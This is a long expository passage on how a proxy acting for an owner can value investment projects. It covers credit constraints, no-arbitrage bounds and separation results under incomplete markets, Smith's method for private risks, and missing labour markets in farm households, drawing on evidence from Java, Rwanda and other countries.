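An owner who can borrow at 20 per cent and earn 60 per cent has a reason to keep borrowing until the return on the last dollar falls to 20 per cent. If returns stay at 60 per cent, something must be stopping them. De Mel and colleagues set out a model in which a household can fund its business from loans, its own assets and the wages of its members. When all three run out, and the household has full insurance, it stops investing at the point where

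$$f'(K) = r + \lambda.$$

Here f′(K) is the return on one more unit of capital, r is the market interest rate and λ is the shadow price of cash, the extra return the household would need before it could spare more cash. If credit is freely available, λ is zero and every business earns the same marginal return. Otherwise, λ should be higher for poorer households and for more able owners, who have better uses for the money.

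The results fit this pattern. Each extra year of schooling added about $1.56 a month to the gain from a $100 grant, and each extra digit an owner could remember in a memory test added $3.80. The gain was smaller for households with more possessions. The owners' own accounts also fit the pattern. About 93 per cent called lack of finance an obstacle to growth, and 89 per cent had received no start-up money from a bank or microfinance lender.

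Fear of risk is another possible explanation. A shopkeeper without insurance might turn down a profitable loan because a bad month could ruin them. If so, the gains from a grant should have been larger for owners who disliked risk or were less sure of their future sales. De Mel and colleagues found neither pattern. But they measured risk aversion with a small-stakes lottery, in which the safe prize was worth about two hours' earnings, and people willing to gamble such small sums may still fear losing a shop.

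For other owners, borrowing may not have been profitable. The average return to women's businesses was no different from zero. This was surprising because women are often thought to have less access to credit. De Mel and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of the women and just over 20 per cent of the men would earn less than the market interest rate on extra capital. This wide variation may also explain why banks hesitated to lend, since they would struggle to tell good prospects from bad ones.

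A borrowing limit also can't explain why successful owners didn't grow by saving. At 5 per cent a month, an owner who reinvested the whole return would double the added capital in about 14 months. Most of the money went into stock and materials, which owners can buy a little at a time, so they didn't need to save up for a large purchase. De Mel and colleagues called this a puzzle and suggested frequent emergencies at home, a lack of places to save, or preferences that change as the moment to save arrives as possible explanations. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff reported in *One-time Transfers of Cash or Capital Have Long-Lasting Effects on Microenterprises* that five years after the grants, men who had received one were still earning $8 to $12 a month more than men who hadn't.

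These explanations call for different investments. If the shopkeeper can't get credit, a proxy with spare cash should put it into the shop. If emergencies keep using up the household's money, a cash reserve may be worth more than extra stock. And if the shopkeeper plans to save but spends the money when it arrives, an investment that is hard to cash in might serve them better than one with a higher present value.

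## Does the market price the project's risks?

An owner can move money between dates by borrowing and lending, but to move it between a boom and a slump, they need securities that pay more in one than in the other. The repair shop in the earlier example costs 50 to set up and will pay 60 in a boom and 90 in a slump. When investors could trade both a bond and a share, the shop was worth 57 to every owner. Now suppose the share stops trading, leaving only the bond, which costs 0.8 and pays 1 next year in either case. The market is now incomplete, and no price shows how much of the 0.8 is for the payment in a boom and how much is for the payment in a slump.

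The bond still limits what the shop can be worth. Sixty bonds cost 48 and never pay more than the shop, so the shop is worth at least 48 to anyone who prefers more money to less. Ninety bonds cost 72 and never pay less than the shop, so nobody should value it above 72. Economists call these limits no-arbitrage bounds, because at any price outside them someone could make a riskless profit. A proxy could safely set up the shop for any owner if it cost 45, but for no owner if it cost 75. The shop costs 50, which is within the bounds, so the right choice depends on the owner.

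Without a market for boom money, each owner has a shadow price for it, the most they would pay today for one more unit in a boom. If the owner can trade bonds freely, their shadow prices for boom money and slump money add up to 0.8. A small stake in the shop is then worth buying if

$$60b + 90(0.8 - b) > 50,$$

where b is the shadow price of boom money. This holds whenever b is below 0.733. The bankruptcy lawyer, whose practice does well in slumps, might have a higher b than that, but the lawyer's circumstances would have to be extreme. If a boom has a 70 per cent chance and the lawyer has the logarithmic utility used earlier, they would have to consume more than 4.7 times as much in a slump as in a boom.

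If the shop cost 60, ordinary owners would disagree about whether to invest. Someone who doesn't mind risk values it at 55.2 and would refuse. A builder who consumes more than 2.3 times as much in a boom as in a slump would want a stake, because the shop pays most when work is scarce. If the share were back on the market, the builder could buy income for a slump more cheaply elsewhere, and both would refuse.

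### Narrowing the range

A range of 48 to 72 is often too wide to be useful. *Beyond Arbitrage* (1996) narrows such ranges by ruling out prices that would make a security an implausibly good deal, as well as prices that would allow a riskless profit. It measures how good a deal is by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of the return. If a boom has a 70 per cent chance and no deal can have a Sharpe ratio above 0.5, the shop is worth between 49.7 and 60.7.

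This limit makes sense for a security that anyone can buy, since investors would bid up the price of a better deal. It is less helpful to a proxy whose owner has to keep the whole shop. The lawyer with plenty of slump money could still value the shop at less than 49.7, whatever other investors thought.

The owner's other business opportunities can also narrow the range, as Chambers and Quiggin point out in *Narrowing the no-arbitrage bounds*. Suppose the owner could also run a decorating business that pays only in a boom, when it brings in 1 for each 0.6 spent. If the owner spent 50 on the shop and 18 on decorating, they would receive 90 whatever happened. A guaranteed 90 is worth 72 today, which is a certain gain of 4 over the cost of the two businesses. The shop is therefore worth at least 54 to anyone with this opportunity, and the proxy can set it up without asking how the owner feels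 about slumps.

### When a traded security has the same risk

An incomplete market can still price a project if some mix of traded securities reproduces the project's payoffs, a condition called spanning. If the weather could turn out in a thousand ways, a complete market would need at least a thousand securities. But if a farm's harvest always varies in proportion to the profits of a listed farming company, that company's shares are enough to value the harvest.

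Peter Diamond's 1967 paper was, according to Kihlstrom and Laffont, the first to study a stock market in an economy with production and incomplete markets for risk. In Diamond's model, a firm's output is the product of two things, one that depends on how much the firm invests and one that depends on luck. Smith summarises the result: if investors can hedge the luck by trading securities, market prices alone determine what the firm should produce. (To hedge a risk is to hold something that gains when the risk goes badly.)

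Suppose the harvest in the earlier example is now 20√I multiplied by a weather factor θ, which can take any number of values. Shares in a neighbouring farm pay exactly θ next year and cost 0.8 each. The harvest then pays the same as 20√I of these shares, which are worth 16√I today. This is the same present value as before, so the best investment is again 64 for every owner. The proxy doesn't need to know the odds of drought or the separate price of a dollar in a dry year. If a listed company is considering expansion, its own shares may serve the same purpose as the neighbour's shares.

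The result assumes that investment changes the size of the harvest but not how the harvest varies with the weather. Irrigation violates this assumption because it adds more in a dry year than in a wet one. The neighbour's shares show the price of a particular mixture of wet-year and dry-year money, and irrigation changes the mixture. Chambers and Quiggin (2002), in *Resource Allocation and Asset Pricing*, objected that the usual models of risky production don't let firms give up output in one circumstance for more in another.

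St-Pierre (2018) shows when Diamond's pattern holds if prices as well as technology are uncertain. Firms in this model buy capital before they know what will happen and hire labour afterwards. The pattern holds if and only if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If such a firm doubles its capital, it can hire twice as many workers and earn twice the profit in every circumstance. If a firm instead runs short of managers or land as it grows, its profits may rise more in some circumstances than in others.

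### When farmers can sell their crop in advance

Farmers face uncertain prices and harvests, and they can trade securities linked to crop prices. In the late 1970s several economists, including Jean-Pierre Danthine and Duncan Holthausen, found a separation result for producers who can sell their output in advance at a fixed price. Such a producer should increase output until making one more unit costs as much as the advance price. The producer's attitude to risk affects only how much of the output to sell in advance.

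That result requires the producer to know exactly how much they will have to sell, and to have a contract for the same product and date. Chambers and Quiggin (1992), in *On Separation Results in Forward and Futures Markets*, showed that it fails if either condition is relaxed. They also argued that few farmers would want a perfectly certain harvest. A farmer who has sold the whole crop in advance at a fair price bears almost no risk, so they can shift some effort towards circumstances in which the crop will sell for more. In their example, the same labour produces different harvests in dry and wet years depending on whether the farmer puts it into irrigation ditches or dams.

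Chambers and Quiggin then found conditions under which separation holds even though both the price and the harvest are uncertain. If there are only two possible circumstances, with a different crop price in each, one contract for advance sale is enough. With more circumstances, farmers need contracts that can be combined with a fixed payment to produce any pattern of payoffs across them. The contracts needn't be for the farmer's own crop.

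Suppose a bushel of a crop will sell for 8, 10 or 13 next year. A bond that pays 1 still costs 0.8. A forward contract, which commits the farmer to sell one bushel at 10, costs nothing to sign. A put option, which gives the right to sell one bushel at 10 without the obligation, costs 0.6.

The option pays 2 if the crop price is 8 and nothing otherwise, so a unit of money in the low-price circumstance costs 0.3. The forward contract costs nothing, gains 2 at the low price and loses 3 at the high one, so a unit of money in the high-price circumstance must cost 0.2. That leaves 0.3 for the middle circumstance. One more bushel in the low-price circumstance brings in 8 there, which is worth 2.4 today, so the farmer can spend up to 2.4 today on producing it. The limit is 3 for a bushel in the middle circumstance and 2.6 for one in the high-price circumstance.

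In *Technological and financial approaches to risk management in agriculture*, Chambers and Quiggin (2004) analysed a case like this one, in which farmers can trade a bond, a forward contract and an option. They assumed only that farmers prefer more income to less. Bold and cautious farmers with the same land and methods should therefore plant the same way but trade the contracts differently.

Separation can hold without spanning. Chambers and Quiggin (2009), in *Separability of stochastic production decisions from producer risk preferences*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for separation that cover some projects no portfolio can copy. In an earlier version of the paper (Chambers and Quiggin, 2003), they showed that when separation holds, the market's pricing of securities also applies to some payoffs that nobody can reproduce by trading. So a proxy who can't find a matching portfolio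 may sometimes still be able to decide on a project without knowing the owner's attitude to risk.

But contracts linked to crop prices don't protect against a risk that doesn't affect those prices. If hail destroys one farmer's field, the price of wheat hardly changes.

### Smith's method for risks that no security covers

Smith divides a project's risks into market risks, which the owner can hedge by trading, and private risks, which the owner has to bear. An oil company can hedge the price of oil but not the chance that a particular well will produce less than expected. Smith accepts that markets leave some risks uncovered and asks which preferences still allow a weaker form of separation, whereas Chambers and Quiggin assume almost nothing about preferences and ask what markets must provide.

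Smith assumes that the owner's utility adds up over time and has the form

$$U = -\sum_t k_t\, e^{-c_t/\rho_t},$$

where c is consumption in year t and the weight k reflects time preference. The remaining number, ρ, is the owner's risk tolerance. Someone with a risk tolerance of 40 is roughly indifferent to an even chance of winning 40 or losing 20. With a tolerance of 5, the same is true of winning 5 or losing 2.5.

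Under this formula, an owner feels the same about a given gamble whether they are rich or poor. This is unrealistic because most people can better afford a loss when they have more money. Smith needs the assumption because an owner's other investments affect how rich they are in a boom or a slump. If wealth changed their attitude to risk, the value of a private risk would depend on those investments, and so on everything that led the owner to choose them. Utility must also add up over time, because otherwise the owner's attitude to risk in one year could depend on their investments in another.

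The method also assumes that traded securities completely cover the market risks, though not the private ones, and that the owner's private information doesn't help predict market prices. The second assumption holds if a farmer learns that a new seed is doing well in one field, but fails if the seed is thriving because of good weather across the whole country, since the same weather will lower the price of the crop.

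The proxy starts with the last year of the project and works back. In each market circumstance, they first replace the private risk with its certainty equivalent. Merton (1977), in *On the Microeconomic Theory of Investment under Uncertainty*, defines this as the guaranteed sum that the investor likes exactly as much as the gamble. For a gamble that pays x with probability π, the certainty equivalent in Smith's method is

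$$CE = -R \ln\left(\sum_i \pi_i\, e^{-x_i/R}\right),$$

where R is the owner's effective risk tolerance in that year. In the final year R is simply ρ. In earlier years it is larger, because the owner can spread a gain or loss over several years of consumption.

The project now pays a fixed sum in each market circumstance, so the proxy can value it at market prices as though markets were complete. The proxy then repeats both steps for each earlier year, back to the present.

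### A farmer with a new seed

Smith illustrates the method with a farmer deciding whether to plant a new seed. Planting costs 130 now. After a year, the crop shows early signs of doing well or badly, and the farmer pays a further 5 or 3 to look after it. A year later, the farmer sells the harvest for either 15 or 10 a bushel. The farmer can hedge the price but not the yield. The table gives Smith's payoffs, with the chance of each yield in brackets, and the certainty equivalents for two levels of risk tolerance.

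| Early signs | Crop price | High yield pays | Low yield pays | Certainty equivalent, tolerance 40 | Certainty equivalent, tolerance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (70%) | 15 | 255 (43%) | 180 (57%) | 198.1 | 182.8 |
| Good (70%) | 10 | 160 (52%) | 110 (48%) | 128.5 | 113.7 |
| Bad (30%) | 15 | 210 (44%) | 150 (56%) | 166.7 | 152.9 |
| Bad (30%) | 10 | 130 (54%) | 100 (46%) | 113.4 | 103.9 |

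The average payoff in the top row is 212. A farmer with a tolerance of 40 would give up about 14 of this to avoid the uncertainty, while one with a tolerance of 5 would give up about 29, leaving little more than the worst outcome.

The proxy next needs the state prices for the two crop prices. The interest rate is 4 per cent, so a guaranteed unit of money costs 0.962 a year ahead. The farmer can also trade a forward contract at 13 a bushel, which costs nothing and gains the buyer 2 if the price is 15 and loses them 3 if it is 10. Together, these give state prices of 0.577 for the high price and 0.385 for the low one. If the early signs are good, a crop belonging to the farmer with a tolerance of 40 is worth

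$$0.577 \times 198.1 + 0.385 \times 128.5 - 5 = 158.7.$$

If the signs are bad, the same calculation gives 136.8.

The early signs are another private risk, so the proxy calculates a second certainty equivalent. The farmer can spread the resulting gain or loss over two years of consumption, so the effective tolerance is 40 + 40/1.04, or about 78.5. At that tolerance, a 70 per cent chance of 158.7 and a 30 per cent chance of 136.8 are together worth the same as receiving 151.5 for certain. Discounted for a year, this is 145.66. Subtracting the 130 spent on planting leaves a project value of 15.66, so the farmer should plant.

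With a tolerance of 5, the crop is worth 144.2 after good signs and 125.2 after bad ones. The certainty equivalent of the two is 134.1, which is worth 129.0 a year earlier. That is about 1.0 less than the cost of planting, so this farmer should not plant. Both farmers have the same land, seed, market prices and beliefs about the harvest.

| Risk tolerance | Value of the project | Decision |
|---|---|---|
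| 5 | −1.0 | Don't plant |
| 20 | 9.7 | Plant |
| 40 | 15.7 | Plant |
| 60 | 18.5 | Plant |
| Unlimited | 25.6 | Plant |

The decision changes at a tolerance of about 5.8, so a proxy who could establish that the farmer's tolerance was above 6 wouldn't need to know it more exactly.

The size of the project matters as much as the farmer's risk tolerance. For the farmer with a tolerance of 40, planting twice the area would be worth 19.4, not 31.3, if the yields of the two halves rose and fell together. Planting eight times the area would be worth about minus 8. The cautious farmer who should refuse the whole project would gain about 1.7 from a tenth share in it. A proxy can therefore often avoid having to estimate the owner's risk tolerance by keeping the owner's stake small, if someone else will take the rest.

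### What the proxy still has to know

To use Smith's method, the proxy needs the owner's risk tolerance and beliefs about the private risks. In the example, those beliefs are the chances of good early signs and of a high yield. If the farmer with a tolerance of 40 thought there was only a 30 per cent chance of good signs, the project would be worth 7.3.

The owner needn't always supply these beliefs. Smith notes that most investors in a large company know little about its private risks and would defer to its managers. A farmer who hires an agronomist would likewise defer to the agronomist about seeds, but the agronomist can't infer the farmer's risk tolerance from expertise about seeds.

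The proxy doesn't need to know the owner's time preference, initial wealth, or beliefs about future market prices. Smith's farmer puts the chance of a high crop price at 47 per cent, which is more pessimistic than the market. This affects how the farmer trades, but not the decision to plant. After good early signs, the farmer sells about 13.9 bushels forward to hedge the crop, and another 4.2 as a bet that the price will fall. A more optimistic farmer with the same risk tolerance would plant and hedge in the same way, but place a different bet.

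Without the forward contract, the farmer can trade only the bond. The crop price becomes a private risk, so the farmer's opinion of it affects the project's value. If the farmer has a tolerance of 40 and puts the chance of a high price at 47 per cent, the project is worth about minus 2.5 and the farmer should not plant. At 60 per cent, it would be worth 4.2. Adding the forward contract therefore raises the project's value and leaves the proxy with one fewer question to ask.

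After the proxy has chosen, the owner still has to divide any windfall between consumption and saving. If the early signs are good, the crop is worth 7.2 more than its certainty equivalent, and the farmer should consume about half of this straight away and save the rest for the following year. The calculation assumes that the farmer will do this. Someone who spent every windfall at once would in effect have a lower risk tolerance.

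### When the owner can't go below zero

Smith's formula allows consumption to be negative, which is impossible in practice. With an initial wealth of 100, the farmer with a tolerance of 40 consumes about 8 in the final year even in the worst case, when the early signs are bad, the price is high and the yield is low. If the farmer starts with only 20, the formula still values the project at 15.66, because the value doesn't depend on wealth, but the plan requires the farmer to consume about minus 20 in that worst case.

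In complete markets, a lower limit on consumption causes no difficulty, because the owner can exchange the whole project for a lump sum today. When private risks remain, this exchange is no longer exact. The owner has to keep some money back in case the harvest fails, and the amount depends on their other investments. Smith points out that the project's value may then also depend on the owner's beliefs about market prices. Poor owners are the most likely to reach the limit, so their proxies may again have to ask questions that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

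### When the assumptions hold only roughly

Few people have the same risk tolerance at every level of consumption, so Smith shows how to put bounds on a project's value when tolerance varies. The proxy finds the lowest and highest tolerance the owner would have over the range of consumption that could occur, then values the project at each. The true value lies between the two results if the other assumptions hold.

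Smith's farmer could consume anywhere from about 8 to 93 in the final year. If the farmer's tolerance stayed between 20 and 60 across that range, the project would be worth between 9.7 and 18.5, and the proxy could plant without knowing more. If tolerance could fall to 5, the project could be worth anywhere from minus 1.0 to 18.5, and the proxy would have to find out how the farmer felt about a very lean year.

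The bounds become narrower as the owner hedges more of the project, and they meet when no private risk is left. They become wider if the owner makes large bets on market prices, because consumption then varies more. So the owner's opinion of the market can affect how well the approximation works, even though it doesn't enter into Smith's exact method.

A proxy may also be able to infer how the owner values a risk from the owner's past choices. Chambers and Quiggin suggest something similar for pricing rainfall insurance. Standard option-pricing formulas don't work for such insurance, because no traded security tracks the rain on a particular farm. But a farmer who spends 0.5 on irrigation to add the last unit of income in a dry year shows that a unit of dry-year income is worth about 0.5 to them today. The proxy can use that figure as the farmer's shadow price to value another project that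 pays in dry years.

This works only if the farmer chose the amount of irrigation carefully and could have chosen slightly more or less. It also works only for small additions, because once a new project has brought in plenty of dry-year money, another unit will be worth less than 0.5.

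## Does the project use or produce things that cannot be traded?

A farmer has a shadow price for dry-year income when no security pays out in dry years. Ordinary things can have shadow prices too, even when nothing is uncertain. If a project uses something the owner can't buy, or produces something the owner can't sell, the project's value may depend on what that thing is worth to that owner.

Economists have studied the problem most closely on small farms, where one household is both the firm and the consumer. Singh, Squire and Strauss (1986), in *Agricultural Household Models*, imagine a household that grows rice on a fixed plot, eats some of it and sells the rest at a fixed price. It can also hire workers at a fixed wage. To make the most profit, it should add labour until the last day's work brings in only as much as the day's wage. Finding that point requires knowing the price of rice,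 the wage and how the harvest responds to labour. It doesn't matter how much rice the family wants to eat or how many days its members want to work, because they can buy or sell the difference.

A proxy could therefore run this farm for profit and leave the family to divide the income between rice, other goods and time off. But if there is no labour market, only the family can work the land. Families with more adults will then farm more intensively, and families that value their free time more will farm less intensively. If there is no market for food either, the family has to grow what it eats, so what it plants depends on its tastes. The Russian economist Alexander Chayanov described farms like these in the 1920s, after observing that peasant households used almost no hired labour.

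### How a missing market creates a shadow price

Suppose a family has T days to divide between farm work, L, and free time, ℓ. Working L days produces a harvest worth F(L). If the family can neither hire workers nor take paid jobs, it consumes the harvest and has T − L days free. It should keep adding farm work until one more day adds just enough consumption to make up for the lost free time:

$$F'(L) = \frac{u_\ell}{u_c} = w^*.$$

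Here F′(L) is what one more day of work adds to the harvest, u_ℓ is the extra utility from one more free day, and u_c is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The ratio w* is the family's shadow wage, the amount of consumption that would just compensate it for a day's work. With a labour market, the family should work the farm until F′(L) equals the market wage, and its preferences don't affect that decision.

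For example, suppose the harvest is worth 20√L, each adult has 100 days in the season, and the family's utility is ln c + ½ ln ℓ. Where there is a labor market, the wage is 1 a day.

| Adults in the family | Farm labour with a labour market | Family's own work with a labour market | Farm labour with no labour market | Shadow wage with no labour market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 50 | 1.41 |
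| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 167 | 150 | 0.82 |

With a labour market, each of the three farms uses 100 days of labour. The single adult hires two-thirds of it, while the family of three has 67 days left over to sell to other farms. Without a market, each family spends half its days on its own farm, so the family of three uses three times as much labour as the single adult. If a proxy still planned 100 days of labour for the single adult's farm, that person would have to work every day of the season.

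Access to a labour market also changes how families respond to prices. If the crop's price rises by 10 per cent, a farm with access should use 121 days of labour instead of 100. Without a labour market, each family in this example works as much as before. A day's work now earns more, which encourages the family to work more, but the family is also richer and wants more time off, and the two effects cancel out. Singh and colleagues note that in Amartya Sen's model of such a household, a higher price can even reduce the harvest.

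Suppose the proxy finds a one-off contract that pays 30 for 25 days of work. At a wage of 1 the work costs 25, so with a labour market every household should accept. Without a labour market, the single adult has to farm less to fit in the contract. They consume 145 instead of 141, but have 42 free days instead of 50. By their own utility function, this is as bad as losing 4 per cent of both consumption and free time. The family of three gains the equivalent of about 2 per cent of both. The contract raises money income in both households, so a proxy who looked only at the money would wrongly accept it for the single adult.

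### When a missing market does no harm

Some things that can't be traded cause the proxy no trouble. Singh and colleagues show that preferences affect production only if the household both produces and consumes the good with the missing market. A family's time meets this condition because the farm uses it and the family also wants it for itself. A field that the family can't sell or rent out doesn't meet it if the family cares only about the crops. The field still has a shadow price, but that price depends on what the land can grow, and every owner would want the proxy to put the land to its most profitable use.

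One working market can also make up for another that is missing. *Farm Household Models*, an online text, gives the example of farms that differ in size but have constant returns to scale. If families can trade neither land nor labour, small farms produce more per hectare because the families on them put more work into each hectare. If families can trade labour but not land, every farm uses the same amount of labour per hectare, and the difference in output per hectare disappears.

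Often a market exists, but buying costs more than selling brings in. A hired worker may need supervision, and a family member who takes a job elsewhere may have to travel. Suppose that hiring costs 1.2 a day in the earlier example, while outside work brings in 0.9. The single adult's shadow wage without trade would be 1.41, so they hire until it falls to 1.2. The family of three would have a shadow wage of 0.82, so its members take outside work until it rises to 0.9. The family of two neither hires nor takes outside work. From the smallest family to the largest, the farms now use 69, 100 and 123 days of labour. Separation still fails, but the farms differ less than they did without a market, because no family's shadow wage can be above 1.2 or below 0.9.

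### Testing for separation on farms in Java

If families can trade labour freely, then the number, age and sex of family members shouldn't predict how much labour the farm uses. Benjamin (1992), in *Household Composition, Labor Markets, and Labor Demand*, turned this into a test, using a 1980 survey of households in rural Java. For rice farms, Benjamin estimated an equation of the form

$$\ln L = \alpha + \beta \ln w + \theta \ln A + \delta_0 \ln n + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{n_i}{n} + \varepsilon,$$

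where L is the total number of days worked on the farm by family and hired workers, w is the wage, A is the area harvested, n is the size of the household, and nᵢ is the number of members in each group by age and sex. Under separation, all the δ terms are zero.

The test can detect several kinds of failure. In a slack season, family members who can't find outside jobs may work on their own farm even though they add little to the harvest. In a busy season, a small family may be unable to hire enough help. In both cases, larger families will use more labour on their farms.

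But family size and labour could be linked even if families can hire freely. Olken (2008) points out in *Labor Lecture 1* that better land might make families richer, leading them to have more children, and might also make more work worthwhile. Benjamin tried to allow for this by controlling for local soil and climate and by comparing farms in the same area. Olken adds that relatives moving in to help with a large harvest would not undermine the test, because a family that could hire freely would not need them.

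Benjamin could not reject separation, and farms did respond to wages. *Household Composition and Labor Demand* (Benjamin 1988), an earlier version of the study, estimated that a 10 per cent higher wage reduced farm labour by 3 to 5 per cent.

*Farms, Families, and Markets* (LaFave and Thomas, 2016) repeated the test with better data and reached the opposite conclusion. It used a survey that visited 4,452 farm households in Central Java up to eleven times between 2002 and 2007. LaFave and Thomas could compare each farm with itself as its household changed, which removed the effect of lasting differences in land or skill. An extra man of working age added roughly 10 to 18 days of labour over four months, on farms that used an average of 72 days. Nine in ten farms hired some workers, so a lack of people to hire does not explain the result.

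A good harvest might still have drawn relatives back to the farm, so LaFave and Thomas looked separately at the 35 per cent of households that had no births, deaths or moves during the study. The composition of these households changed only because people grew older, for example when a 19-year-old turned 20 and entered the next age group. The harvest can't affect ageing, yet these changes still predicted farm labour.

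The test doesn't identify which market has failed, and a lack of credit or insurance could produce the same result as a shortage of jobs. LaFave and Thomas found evidence against one explanation, that hired workers need more supervision than relatives. Household composition predicted the amount of labour used for harvesting, which is easy to supervise, as well as for preparing land, which is harder. They could not reject separation among the 15 per cent of households that spent most per person, but the estimates for this group were imprecise. FORRT's page on *Farms, Families, and Markets* lists two attempts to reproduce the study from its original data and code, at least one of which succeeded. This gives some reassurance about the calculations, but not about the survey.

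### Why the two studies disagree

LaFave and Thomas think it unlikely that Java's markets had become worse since 1980. They suspect that the earlier survey missed most of the work families did on their own farms. In Benjamin's data, the average rice farm used 104.5 days of labour a year, of which the family supplied only 26.3, or about one day a fortnight for the whole household. In another part of the same survey, household heads reported that family members had worked 42.7 hours in the family business the previous week, which would come to 200 to 250 days a year. An anthropological study of Javanese rice farmers from the same period found about 202 days.

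Unrecorded family labour could hide a failure of separation, because family labour is the part of farm labour most likely to rise with family size. LaFave and Thomas tested this by reweighting their data to match the low average in Benjamin's. They could no longer reject separation when they measured household composition as Benjamin did and compared each farm with itself over time.

This is only a partial explanation. LaFave and Thomas rejected separation again when they stopped comparing each farm with itself, even with the reweighted data. Benjamin had only one survey, so could not have made that comparison. Nobody can now check the original records, because Indonesia's statistics agency no longer has them. The later study is still the stronger evidence, because it measured family labour by asking each family member and followed the same farms for years.

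### Irrigation in Rwanda

A failure of separation can also stop farmers from using a valuable technology. In *Factor Market Failures and the Adoption of Irrigation in Rwanda*, Jones, Kondylis and colleagues (2022) studied three government schemes that gave farmers free water. Each canal had to follow a gentle slope around a hillside, so farmers could use its water on plots just below it but not on similar plots just above it. Jones and colleagues compared the two groups of plots, using four years of data on 1,688 plots, and estimated that irrigation raised annual cash profits by 43 to 62 per cent. Yet four years after the canals opened, farmers were irrigating only 30 per cent of the plots that had access to water.

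Irrigation let families grow vegetables in the dry season, but it took a lot of work, most of which they did themselves. When Jones and colleagues valued that work at the market wage, the gain fell from 43 to 62 per cent to between a 9 per cent loss and a 2 per cent gain. They caution that the market wage may be too high a price for family labour. The right price is each family's own shadow wage. A family whose members have little else to do might keep most of the gain, while a busy family might be better off leaving the field dry. A proxy who went by cash profits would irrigate for both families, even if this left the busy one worse off.

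When access to water led farmers with several plots to irrigate one more plot, they became 64 to 70 percentage points less likely to irrigate a second. If markets were complete, having water on one plot wouldn't affect what a farmer did with another, because the farmer could hire more labour or rent out the second plot. The reduction was 37 to 78 per cent smaller in households with two extra members, and 45 to 90 per cent larger in households one standard deviation wealthier.

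This pattern suggests a problem with labour markets more than with credit, since wealthier households should find it easier to pay for seed and fertiliser. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues gave randomly chosen farmers free kits with everything they needed to grow vegetables except labour. The kits had no effect on how many farmers grew vegetables.

### Which farmers have separation

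Other studies have found failures of separation. *Agricultural factor markets in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that farm labour in Ethiopia rises with household size until a household has about seven members. Kee-Tui, Josephson and Michler, in *Farmer Family Firms and Missing Markets*, found incomplete markets among Philippine rice farmers surveyed between 1970 and 2016. *The Shadow Wage of Child Labor* tests separation more directly by estimating shadow wages in rural Nepal and comparing them with market wages. It also concludes that separation doesn't fit the data.

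But markets may be complete enough for some farmers and not for others. In *Farm Profits, Prices and Household Behavior* (2025), LaFave, Peet and Thomas tested separation using what families consume instead of how much labour they use. Under separation, farm profits should affect a family's consumption only through its income. The researchers rejected this for small farmers in rural Indonesia but not for larger ones.

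*Smallholders, Market Failures, and Agricultural Production* reports the same division in India. It estimates that smallholders could raise their revenue by almost 9 per cent if they moved labour between activities as readily as larger farmers do. A shortage of paid jobs probably prevents this. The shortage does less harm to larger farmers because they need to hire workers anyway and can use the wage they pay as the price of labour.

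A proxy may therefore learn more from whether and how the owner takes part in a market than from whether the market exists. An owner who regularly hires help has a shadow wage close to the cost of hiring. But an owner who has never hired anyone and can't find outside work could have almost any shadow wage, even in a village with a busy labour market.

### Skills, health and homes

People can sell their time by the day, but they can't sell their future working life outright. An engineer with ten years' training can't sell the training and buy a vineyard with the money. To earn a return on a skill, a person usually has to do the work themselves. A proxy choosing between two training courses for someone can look up what graduates of each earn, but also needs to know which job that person would rather do.

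Farmers can have such preferences too. In a chapter of the book by Singh and colleagues, Ramon Lopez considers families who care whether they work on their own farm or for someone else. Using Canadian data, he found that the evidence didn't support separation. A model that assumed separation implied that a 10 per cent rise in wages would lead families to work 1.9 per cent more in total. Without that assumption, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Singh and colleagues point out that Lopez gave no margins of error for these estimates, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

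A good market can protect an owner's profits without protecting the owner's health. In another chapter, Mark Pitt and Mark Rosenzweig found that the profits of Indonesian farms depended little on the farmer's health, because families could hire workers to replace a farmer who fell ill. A proxy who monitored only the farm's profits might therefore not notice that the owner was ill. The accounts also would not show whether a plan had increased profits by exhausting the owner.

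Homes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a house would sell for 300,000 to an ordinary buyer, but a developer who wants to demolish it offers 360,000. The owner raised a family there, knows everyone on the street and wouldn't willingly leave for less than 450,000. A proxy who accepts the offer appears to have made 60,000, but has left the owner 90,000 short of what would compensate them. But if the owner would be just as happy in the house across the road, which is for sale at 300,000, and moving costs 15,000, their own house is worth at most 315,000 to them. The proxy could then safely sell, though only the owner can say whether the house across the road is as good.

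The same applies to much of what households do for themselves. Singh and colleagues mention cooking, home maintenance and bringing up children. If a family already buys some of its meals and likes them as much as home cooking, the price of a bought meal is the right value for a cooked one, but an evening with one's children has no equivalent price.

A project can also produce something the owner values but can't sell. A ground-floor bedroom may add little to a house's sale price but allow an elderly parent to move in. A proxy who counted only the sale price would turn down a project the owner would pay for.

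### Could the proceeds buy it back?

The proxy can begin by listing everything the plan would use up and asking whether the plan's proceeds could buy each thing back. For example, the plan might be to turn the ground floor of the owner's home into a café that the owner will run.

| What the plan uses up | Could the proceeds buy it back? | What the proxy should do |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, ingredients and a builder's time | Yes | Use market prices |
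| The owner's mornings | Yes, if a manager could run the café | Deduct a manager's wage |
| The ground-floor rooms | Perhaps, if the builder could restore them | Deduct the cost of restoring them and the rent of similar rooms until then |
| The health of an owner with a bad back | No | Ask the owner |
| A mural that the owner's late mother painted on the wall | No | Ask the owner, or leave the wall alone |

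If the proceeds could replace everything on the list and still leave a profit, the plan is safe for every owner, because anyone who dislikes the result can pay to replace what they lost and keep the profit.

If the café can't cover a manager's wage, it might still suit an owner who would enjoy running it. The proxy then needs only a rough idea of how much the owner values their time. If the café would earn 20 for each hour the owner worked, the proxy has to judge whether the owner would do that work for 20 an hour. Past choices may help, since someone who recently turned down similar work at 25 an hour probably wouldn't accept 20.

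The replacement also has to be available when the owner wants it. In the Javanese survey, only 5 per cent of households bought or sold any land between 2002 and 2007, so a family that sold a field and regretted it might have had to wait years for another. And no amount of money can reverse some losses, such as the owner's death. This limit matters especially for powerful AI systems.

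## Are there several owners, or one large enough to move prices?

A proxy often has to choose one plan for several people. Three heirs may own a single farm, and a listed company's decision to build a factory applies to all its shareholders.

If markets are complete and frictionless and the firm is too small to move prices, the owners will still agree on the plan with the highest present value. Otherwise, the manager may need another way to choose a plan.

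### When the market doesn't price every risk

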